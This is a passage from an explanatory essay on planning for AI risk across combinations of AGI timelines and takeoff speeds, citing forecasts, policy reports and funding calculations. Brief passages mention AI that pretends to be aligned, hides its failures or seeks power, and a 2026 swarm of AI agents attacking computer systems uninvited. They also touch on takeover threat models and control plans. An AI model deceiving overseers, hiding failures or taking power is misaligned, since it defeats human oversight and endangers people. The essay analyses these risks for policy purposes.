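| Pause on software research only | Later, by an amount not modelled | Higher peak speed by Riché's argument; length not modelled | More software improvements left to find |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Superhuman AI Researcher about 2 months later | About 1.5 to 3 months longer, up to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Not modelled |
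| Wait of 14 days | Superhuman AI Researcher about 2 weeks later | About 2 weeks longer, up to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Not modelled |
| One training run delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Research share of computing power cut from 66% to 20% | Later; research effort falls to very roughly 60% | Longer, by an amount not estimated here | Research computing could jump 3.3-fold |
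| Limit on monthly risk | Not modelled | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Plan A | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030, as a goal | Perhaps a decade instead of a year, as a goal | Large, but not modelled |

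## What each combination asks of planners

Slowing AI down only helps if people use the extra time well, and how they should use it depends on the combination of timeline and takeoff speed. They can leave a good deal of safety research until more powerful systems exist if takeoff is slow, but probably not if it is fast. Planners in companies, governments and foundations have to divide their money and effort before they know how fast takeoff will be.

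| | Short, fast | Short, slow | Long, fast | Long, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who leads** | Probably one of today's top US companies | Today's top companies, with rivals catching up during takeoff | Perhaps whoever finds a missing idea | Unclear; by 2045, China about as likely as the US |
| **Warning** | Months | Years | Possibly almost none | Many years |
| **When most safety work can happen** | Now, plus a few months with AI help | During takeoff | Before takeoff | Before and during takeoff |
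| **Whether law can react** | Only with rules agreed beforehand | Yes, several times | Only with rules already in force | Yes |

The answers about who leads are mostly based on Forethought's view. Forethought thinks a US company will very likely be first if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, but it sees a substantial chance that China will be ahead by 2035.

### Short timelines and a fast takeoff

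If AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence follows within a year, new laws will probably come too late. Members of Congress introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still a bill in August 2026, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues. Those 15 months are already longer than the takeoff would last.

Much of the work would therefore fall to the companies building AI. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote in January 2025 that AI could plausibly replace a leading lab's top researchers by 2027. He found the published plans for that case inadequate and thought it was becoming irresponsible for companies to act without a clear one. A commenter pointed out that he assumed governments wouldn't react in time, so his plan left out work that could get the US government involved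 or help it act sensibly once it was. This objection is stronger now that Amodei is asking for legislation.

Companies can act faster than a legislature if they settle the rules beforehand. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes policies in which companies commit to strengthening their security or safeguards if one of their models turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. Fist and colleagues want the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's centre for testing AI, to write similar guidelines for automated AI research. If a company crossed a risk threshold, the government would consider how to move staff and chips into safety research, defences and wider use of existing AI.

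*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that governments choose concrete signs that would make them reconsider their plans, but warns against automatic triggers, which tie each sign to a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and none of these milestones changed policy much by itself. People dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on things nobody foresaw.

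This is good advice if takeoff lasts five years. If it lasts eight months, there is little time for the dispute, and a slightly wrong rule may be better than none.

Some of these preparations would be expensive mistakes if AGI were decades away. Clark (2025), in *What if the timelines are correct?*, gives three examples:

- Extreme security would make life unpleasant for a lab's staff and slow its research. After a few years the lab might give up on security measures it had found so onerous.
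- Compulsory outside testing before release would add friction and could provoke a backlash, as California's SB 1047 bill did in 2024.
- Dramatic public warnings about specific misuses would look like false alarms if the misuses never happened, and might also give somebody the idea.

If timelines were short but takeoff slow, less of this would be wasted, because companies would have time to correct badly written rules.

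### Short timelines and a slow takeoff

Altman considered this combination the safest. Today's leading companies start out ahead but may not stay there. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, expect that a slow takeoff would give competitors time to catch up and that developers would license copies of their AI for many uses. The balance of power would then change less, and less would depend on any single system behaving well.

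They also think safety research might become several times more valuable during takeoff, and that growing public concern might lead people to do hundreds of times as much of this research as before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people choosing policies should try to make takeoff slow, but that people doing safety research today should mostly prepare for a fast takeoff, because so little other work will get done in that case.

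Suppose researchers put 1,000 years of work into safety if takeoff is fast and 100,000 if it is slow. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the total, an extra year of work now is worth 100 times as much in the fast case. Even if a fast takeoff has only a 10% chance, it accounts for about 11 times as much of that year's expected benefit as a slow one.

This calculation treats early and late work as interchangeable, which is doubtful. Someone who trains the field's later leaders, or proves a result they all build on, may achieve more in the slow case than the calculation suggests.

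Governments can learn from systems already in use. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing employment policy on measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity rather than on forecasts. If each round of legislation takes 18 months, a five-year takeoff leaves time for three rounds. But governments would still have to prepare retraining programmes and more generous unemployment insurance beforehand, because those take years to set up.

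Sarma and colleagues want security policy to move sooner. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous from the day it exists, even if the company never sells it. Governments therefore need access to models before release and staff who know how to test them.

Planners could also leave some problems for AI to solve. Forethought thinks a slower takeoff makes it more likely that people will have human-level AI under control for a long time. They could then "hire" as many copies as they could afford, without recruiting or training them. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists reasons why some challenges can't wait for an aligned superintelligence. Some arise too early, some opportunities close early, early decisions set precedents, and some measures take a long time to have any effect. For example, an AI might quickly design an excellent unemployment scheme,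 but a legislature would still have to pass it.

If takeoff turns out to be fast, the main drawback of this strategy is lost time, because a government that waits for labour statistics might get its evidence after the important decisions have been made. If timelines turn out to be long, the loss is smaller. Officials would have to revise rules written for today's models, but they would already have some practice at it.

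### Long timelines and a fast takeoff

Long timelines with a fast takeoff are probably the hardest combination to plan for. Nobody knows what the AI will look like or who will build it, and the takeoff may follow many years in which nothing alarming happens. If Byrnes is right that the last stretch takes little work, the builder could even be a small team that no government is watching.

Most safety research would have to come before takeoff, when researchers know least about what they are preparing for, a problem Cotton-Barratt and Ord call nearsightedness. For instance, today's models do much of their reasoning in words that people can read. Wiblin reports that Ord considers this an extraordinary safety advantage and thinks research that gave it up for a meaningful gain in ability could be among the most harmful ever done. Protecting readable reasoning is very valuable if AGI grows out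 of language models, but it might be useless if AGI comes from a brain-like algorithm that doesn't reason in words.

A late, fast takeoff favours basic research that doesn't depend on one AI design. Ord, a philosopher, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people who work on AI risk probably undervalue projects that need five or more years to produce results, including foundational research and new academic fields. He thinks everyone should plan for a wide range of dates, and his own 80% range for transformative AI is 3 to 100 years away. His advice isn't specific to a fast takeoff, but if takeoff is both late and fast, work that takes a long time to mature may be most of what researchers can usefully do.

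The institutions also have to survive a change of technology. Sarma and colleagues recommend investing in technical expertise and in the ability to test and track AI, because these would keep their value even if AGI came from a fundamentally different approach. They also recommend monitoring that can detect sudden jumps instead of only extending trends. They proposed this for short timelines, but it would be at least as useful here. Monitors would need to look beyond the big companies' benchmark scores, since a new method might do badly on every benchmark until shortly before it did very well.

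Staying ready through years when little happens is another problem. An institution with a 95% chance of surviving each annual budget has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. Ord also worries that if nothing transformative has happened by 2035, people may dismiss the whole idea of AI risk. He advises against saying things now that will make the field look discredited later, which is hard to reconcile with the loud warnings that might help if timelines are short.

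If AGI arrives in 2028, much of this effort will have been wasted. Ord roughly estimates this risk for a book that takes about five years to have any influence. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. For someone who puts the chance at 70%, the book keeps only 30% of its value, so it is worth writing only if, before this discount, it would do more than three times as much good as their best quick project. If timelines are long but takeoff is slow, the research keeps most of its value, and only the constant watch for sudden jumps proves unnecessary.

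### Long timelines and a slow takeoff

If AGI is decades away and takeoff lasts years, governments can follow their ordinary practice of passing a law, seeing what happens, and amending it. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, a 2024 comparison of three broad plans, favours a roughly similar approach, Cooperative Development, if AGI is more than 20 years away, even if alignment is hard. Under this plan, countries regulate AI together and build defensive technologies, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous AI spreads.

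The other two plans suit shorter timelines. If AGI is less than five years away and alignment is fairly easy, a national project to build it first becomes more attractive. If alignment is very hard or AGI is extremely close, a global moratorium becomes more attractive. Countries that start by cooperating can still switch to a race or a moratorium, but a country that starts a race will struggle to win back its rivals' trust. If timelines are long, racing too early also brings AGI closer without necessarily giving the country a lasting advantage.

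The comparison assumes that all three plans are feasible in principle, but Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI as close to impossible at present. Private companies control the most advanced models, and the US and China are competing for supremacy. Present conditions matter less on long timelines, since the politics of 2040 could be very different.

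The *Analysis* also claims that a longer wait for AGI logically implies more gradual progress from now on. That leaves out the case where progress stalls for a long time until somebody finds a missing idea, so its advice about long timelines doesn't apply there.

Building a field or a movement can have enormous effects over such periods. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls that ten years earlier he hadn't understood what the researcher Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now employs hundreds of people, and governments compete for their advice. Ord also co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income. It took 17 years to pass 10,000 members. Forethought's list of slow investments includes AI safety research in China and support for junior politicians who may later hold more influential offices.

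On a 2027 timeline, most of these achieve very little. For example, a student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 graduates in 2030. Less is lost by preparing for 2027 if AGI doesn't arrive by then, because the research community can move on to other problems. This is a reason to do urgent work first, but only up to a point, because nobody can compress 17 years of growth into the last three.

### Where effort achieves most

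Forethought has tried to work out whether effort achieves more if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It calls the amount that effort achieves "leverage" and considers two kinds of work:

- **Preventing an AI takeover.** The value of this work is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
- **Improving the future in other ways,** such as preventing coups. The value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI doesn't take over.

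For the first kind, two researchers separately estimated how good the future would be, measured as the chance of reaching something close to the best possible future. They split that chance into four probabilities. Each row assumes that there is no AI takeover and that everything in the rows above has gone well. The first researcher's number comes first in each cell.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
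| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 16.0% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They avoid locking in mistakes and can bargain with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| **Reported product** | **0.21, 0.044** | **0.27, 0.068** | **0.14, 0.043** |

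The first row shows why the middle date does best. For 2027, the first researcher gives the US an 85% chance of a decisive advantage over every other country and, if it gets one, a 22% chance of a coup. China gets a 10% chance of such an advantage and, if that happens, a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power. The combined risk is about 24%. By 2045, the chance that a US advantage leads to a coup has fallen to 7%, partly because takeoff is slower, but China's chance of a decisive advantage has risen to 50%. The combined risk is then about 27%, compared with about 20% for 2035.

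Based on the reported products, the future is worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case by one estimate, and 54% more by the other. So a planner who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do better to focus on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points, depending on the estimate.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that condition, because few others would be working on the problem in time. Funders probably don't, because short timelines leave too few people and projects to absorb tens of billions of dollars. On longer timelines, new organisations can grow and funders may be able to pay for research by controlled AIs. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates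 would multiply its resources by two to six.

For the second kind of work, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for 2045, because it thinks takeover is less likely on longer timelines. It couldn't tell whether the possible improvements would be larger or smaller by then.

All of these numbers are very rough. Forethought calls several of them "illegible guesses" and says a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. It initially expected longer timelines to come out best, and changed its view mostly because of China.

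The arithmetic also seems to contain an error. The first researcher's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. That makes the advantage of 2035 over 2045 about 75% instead of the reported 93%, but doesn't change the order of the dates. The two researchers disagree far more about how many people have good enough values, but this hardly affects the comparison between dates, because a probability that is low for all three mostly cancels out.

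A planner also has to multiply leverage by the probability of each date, which Forethought deliberately leaves out. If full automation is twice as likely in 2027 as in 2035, the required reduction in risk falls from 1.3–1.5 points to about 0.7. The forecasts of November 2026 therefore considerably strengthen the case for urgent work, even if every number in the table is right.

The comparison is less useful for choosing among all four combinations. Forethought assumes that later automation goes with a slower takeoff, so it gives no estimate for short timelines with a slow takeoff or long timelines with a fast one.

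### Measures that help in all four

Some measures are worth taking whichever combination occurs. Fist and colleagues found 23 that would have little downside, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never became dangerous. They excluded measures that would systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

**Security.** If somebody steals a leading model, more people can misuse it and the developer has less lead time for safety work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists security among the few things that reduce risk generally. It also describes a scenario where countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, which requires them to see each other's progress. Very strong security could make that standoff less stable. Together with Clark's worry about what extreme security does to a lab, this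 suggests that a solid basic level of security helps in every combination, but the strictest level helps only on short timelines.

**Evaluation.** Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, so Sarma and colleagues want governments to pay for organisations that keep writing new ones. Fist and colleagues would give CAISI at least $84 million a year and place some of its staff inside AI companies. We might learn little about a completely new kind of AI from tests of language models, but people who already knew how to test models and had access to them could write new tests quickly.

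**The ability to slow down.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt AI development on demand. It argues that even people who doubt AI will escape human control should want one, because the same powers would help against terrorism and other threats. One missing part is a way for rival countries to check each other's chip use without seeing secrets. Possible methods include spot checks on computations and power meters that show what kind of work a data centre is doing. Barely 50 people in the world work on this, according to Fist and colleagues.

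An off switch of this kind works mainly by controlling large numbers of chips. If Byrnes is right that AGI could be trained on a single gaming chip, governments would have nothing large enough to switch off. The switch would help a lot in three of the combinations, but perhaps not much in the fourth, where AGI arrives after a long wait for a missing idea.

Measures that are useful in every combination may not be enough in any of them. Amodei writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, have so far concentrated on policies that keep options open, prepare for a fast reaction or give the world better information. In 2025 Clark, who had supported such measures for years, said they would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027.

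### Measures that help in one and hurt in another

Clark also counts investment in chip manufacturing and electricity as something nobody would regret, because it would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. But this test varies only the arrival date, not takeoff speed. If takeoff is slow, more chips mean cheaper AI and more of it for defence and safety research. If a missing idea turns up in 2040, the extra chips add to the overhang. The *Analysis* is more careful, saying that Cooperative Development should support a big early build-out only if it speeds up defensive technologies enough to make up for the lost time.

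*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that policy on chip manufacturing is unlikely to make much difference. But after a discussion with a commenter, its author added that export controls probably would.

Those controls have a similar problem. On short timelines, they help the US stay ahead of China, which Fist and colleagues want partly to give the US more time to manage risks. But Ord points out that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response, and might have overtaken the US because of the controls. Fist and colleagues include extending the American lead among their seven low-regret areas, but on long timelines the controls could be one of the more regrettable policies on the list.

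Planners face the same kind of choice with money and politics. Forethought thinks that shares in today's leading AI companies are most useful to a safety funder if timelines are short. If timelines are longer, a crash could wipe out much of the shares' value, or other companies could overtake today's leaders. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 has to work with today's governments and companies, and may reasonably compromise a good deal to keep their attention. Ord advises people planning for later dates to compromise their values less for this, since someone else may be in charge by 2035.

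## What the four-way table leaves out

Planners who know how to prepare for each combination still have to decide how much to spend on each one. That depends on how likely each combination is, which can't be determined from separate forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed alone.

### How likely each combination is

Suppose a foundation thinks short and long timelines are equally likely, and fast and slow takeoffs are too. If the two questions are unrelated, each combination has a 25% chance. If they are correlated, the chances might look like this:

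| Combination | No correlation | Short goes with fast | Short goes with slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, fast | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Short, slow | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Long, fast | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Long, slow | 25% | 40% | 10% |

Each date and each takeoff speed still has a 50% chance in every column. But if the foundation divides $100 million in proportion to the chances of the four combinations, it spends between $10 million and $40 million on short timelines with a fast takeoff, depending on the column. This split is best if the four combinations matter equally and the benefit in each grows with the logarithm of what the foundation spends on it.

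The correlation can also determine whether a project is worth funding. Suppose a $10 million programme of basic safety research would be worth $50 million if AGI came late with a fast takeoff, and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is $12.5 million with no correlation, $5 million if short timelines go with a fast takeoff, and $20 million if they go with a slow one, so the foundation should reject it only in the second case. The correlation makes no difference for a project that helps in any fast takeoff, early or late, because the chance of a fast takeoff is 50% in all three columns.

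The main forecasting models support the "short goes with fast" column, though probably with a weaker correlation than these numbers imply. The even odds on short timelines may also be outdated. A foundation that accepted the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts might put 90% on short timelines. If four in five short timelines still lead to a fast takeoff, the chance of short timelines with a fast takeoff is 72%, and with a slow takeoff 18%. Reversing the correlation swaps those two figures. The sign of the correlation therefore matters more than it did with even odds, while the late combinations hardly matter.

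### AGI in eight years with a two-year takeoff

Some plausible futures don't fit any of the four cells. Suppose AGI arrives in eight years and takeoff lasts two. A planner who divides short from long timelines at ten years, and fast from slow takeoffs at one year, will call this a short timeline with a slow takeoff. A planner who sets those lines at five years and three years will put it in the opposite cell, a long timeline with a fast takeoff. The usual advice to the first planner is to leave most safety research until takeoff, and the usual advice to the second is to finish it beforehand.

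Neither piece of advice fits well. A doctoral student who starts now could graduate with three years to spare, so slow investments in people are still worthwhile. A two-year takeoff would leave time for about one 18-month round of legislation, so governments could correct their rules once but not keep revising them.

Lifland's December 2025 forecast gave this middle ground substantial probability, with an implied 30% chance that takeoff would last between one and three years. The *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* criticises debates about AI for concentrating on extremes, and adds a middle band of 5 to 20 years for timelines. If alignment is moderately difficult in that band, ordinary regulation may fail because AI can pretend to be aligned, but there would still be time to develop something better. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues,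 2026) similarly uses four scenarios for AI progress instead of two.

### Opposite policies in the same cell

Suppose that in two worlds, AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence follows eight months later. In the first, today's training methods keep working as AI gets cleverer, so the main dangers come from people who misuse it. The *Analysis* favours a national project here, because a government that built safe AI first could use it to protect everyone else.

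In the second world, any sufficiently clever AI trained with today's methods tries to take power. Who wins the race then makes no difference, because the winner can't control the AI. A national project would only make the disaster happen sooner, and the *Analysis* favours a global moratorium.

It may be hard to tell which world we are in, but the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. Stopping in the first world delays the benefits and may help a rival who cheats, while racing in the second could kill everyone. This is a reason to lean towards a moratorium when unsure, although the *Analysis* describes it as the hardest of its three strategies to achieve.

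Political will can also reverse a policy. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by the amount of political will available. With strong international cooperation, developers get about ten years for safety work. With less will, the US government secures one to three years, or a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. With almost none, a small team inside a company does what it can with little computing power. Greenblatt's estimates of AI takeover risk range from 7% to 75%. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, political will could matter more than the difference between neighbouring cells.

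Even when AGI comes early and takeoff is fast, the right plan can depend on who is willing to act. If governments are ready to enforce a ten-year slowdown, developers should keep AI at a level they can control. Putting it in charge of making its successors safe before they understand it much better would be reckless. If only one company is willing to act and its rivals are six months behind, an early handover might be the best available choice. Greenblatt's plan for that company is to hand the safety work over to AI quickly, even if the result is "janky".

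The table also leaves out how many developers are near the front. A six-month lead covers most of an eight-month takeoff but only a sixth of a three-year one. The *Analysis* therefore compares the speed of takeoff with how fast AI technology spreads. If rivals can quickly copy each advance, ordinary deterrence might keep the peace. If they can't, large gaps open between countries, giving each more reason to race.

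Takeoff speed is also an unreliable guide to how much warning people get. A five-year takeoff might give no clear warning if AI hid its failures. Warning can also come before anyone has built superintelligence, as it did in 2026 when a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems uninvited. Two takeoffs of the same length can also differ in how much of the improvement comes in one jump, and after a big jump, people can learn little about the new model from tests of the old one.

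### Policies that move the world between cells

Political will can also change which cell the world ends up in. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence by ten years and make takeoff much longer. Planners using a forecast of early AGI and fast takeoff therefore need to know whether it already accounts for attempts to prevent that outcome.

Two policies can aim for the same cell and fail in different ways. Plan A holds back algorithms while the stock of chips keeps growing. One commenter on *AI 2040* preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let research on algorithms continue more slowly, and thought this would often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. If Plan A collapsed, companies would already have the chips for a very fast takeoff, whereas after a collapse of the commenter's plan they would still have to build those chips, though they would have better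 algorithms.

Another commenter wanted to restrict what AI researchers can publish, because somebody might discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Such a discovery would defeat either plan. Kokotajlo argued that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, although the project was open to stricter measures given enough political will.

A planner therefore has to estimate where a policy is likely to lead, including when it fails. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if nobody intervenes, 10% if a treaty slows AI down and holds, and 60% if the treaty collapses and leaves a late, very fast takeoff. These are the results of campaigning for the treaty under two sets of invented odds:

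| | Hopeful odds | Gloomy odds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty holds | 50% | 20% |
| Nobody signs it | 30% | 30% |
| Treaty collapses | 20% | 50% |
| **Overall risk of catastrophe** | **29%** | **44%** |

The campaign lowers the risk by 11 percentage points in the first case and raises it by 4 in the second. The risk in each cell is the same in both cases, so a planner who knew only those risks couldn't tell whether to campaign.

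*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* deals with this by sorting futures by what governments do: halt AI together, run a US national project, leave companies mostly alone, or threaten to sabotage each other. It also considers how the world could move between these scenarios, for example if the people running a national project decided the work was too dangerous and pushed for a halt. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium under threats of sabotage, and high under the other two. But these ratings largely follow from how it describes each scenario. The low rating assumes that the halt works, while someone choosing a policy also has to allow for the possibility that it fails.

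### A richer set of scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials a more detailed set of futures. It scores each one from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: how capable AI is, how widely available it is, how secure it is, how much people use it, how many workers it replaces, and how far countries cooperate. These scores allow 15,625 combinations, from which the office developed five scenarios using research and expert judgement.

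Scenarios with the same progress in AI can differ in other ways. In both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028 and capability scores only 1, though even that means AI substantially better than today's. Slow Burn scores 4 for security, because defenders mostly keep up with attackers. Open Frontier scores 2, because models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones and attackers generally outpace defenders. A minister who knew only that AI progress had slowed might relax in both worlds, which would be a serious mistake in Open Frontier.

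Another pair of scenarios shows why employment policy needs more than a forecast of AI's abilities. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can by 2030 do most of what a remote worker does. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. In "Transformation Economy", companies replace a large share of cognitive workers and most of the profits go overseas. People in the first scenario might need help changing jobs, while the second might require a new way to support people who can't find one.

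The scenarios end in 2030, so they offer little information about long timelines, although the Government Office for Science adds a short outlook to 2040 for each. After Slow Burn, a new kind of AI might bring sudden breakthroughs, and institutions might either have used the extra time to prepare or be caught off guard. Slow Burn could therefore be followed by either a slow takeoff or a fast one.

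The office also leaves out any response by the UK government, so that officials can try different policies against the same background. This makes the scenarios useful for checking whether a policy would work in several futures. But the office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the foundation with $100 million would have to supply its own probabilities before it could divide the money.

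### Why a simple table is still useful

Adding the five missing factors to the table as yes-or-no questions would increase it from four cells to 128. Nobody could write a good plan for each cell, and there is little evidence for estimating so many probabilities. Whoever makes the table has to leave out most of the combinations, and readers may not notice which ones are missing.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that built its own AI scenarios, shows how this can happen. It started with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations. It then discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It had already dropped from its core questions whether AI goes from doing half of AI research to superintelligence in under a month.

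One of its rules for discarding combinations seems to exclude more than the centre intended. The rule excludes any world without an international agreement where one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else but the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Those conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but both can be true if it is Chinese, because an American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead. The rule removes 64 of the 512 combinations, including the worlds where China has a clear lead and there is no agreement. Forethought thinks China could well be ahead by 2035, so these worlds matter to anyone planning for long timelines.

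A table with four cells makes it much harder to lose a possibility this way. Someone who says that late AGI must arrive gradually has to explain why the cell for long timelines and a fast takeoff is empty. If they recommend hurrying because early AGI is safer, they have to say why it would come with a slow takeoff. Even the five final scenarios of the centre's detailed exercise fit a simple picture. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents them on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated AI development is.

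A table of timelines and takeoff speeds is also enough to reject some plans. For example, a government's plan to wait for takeoff before writing its first AI law fails if takeoff lasts eight months, regardless of how easy alignment is or how many companies are competing. Judging a plan to win a race to AGI also requires asking how hard alignment is, because the plan could protect people if alignment is easy and kill them if it is hard.
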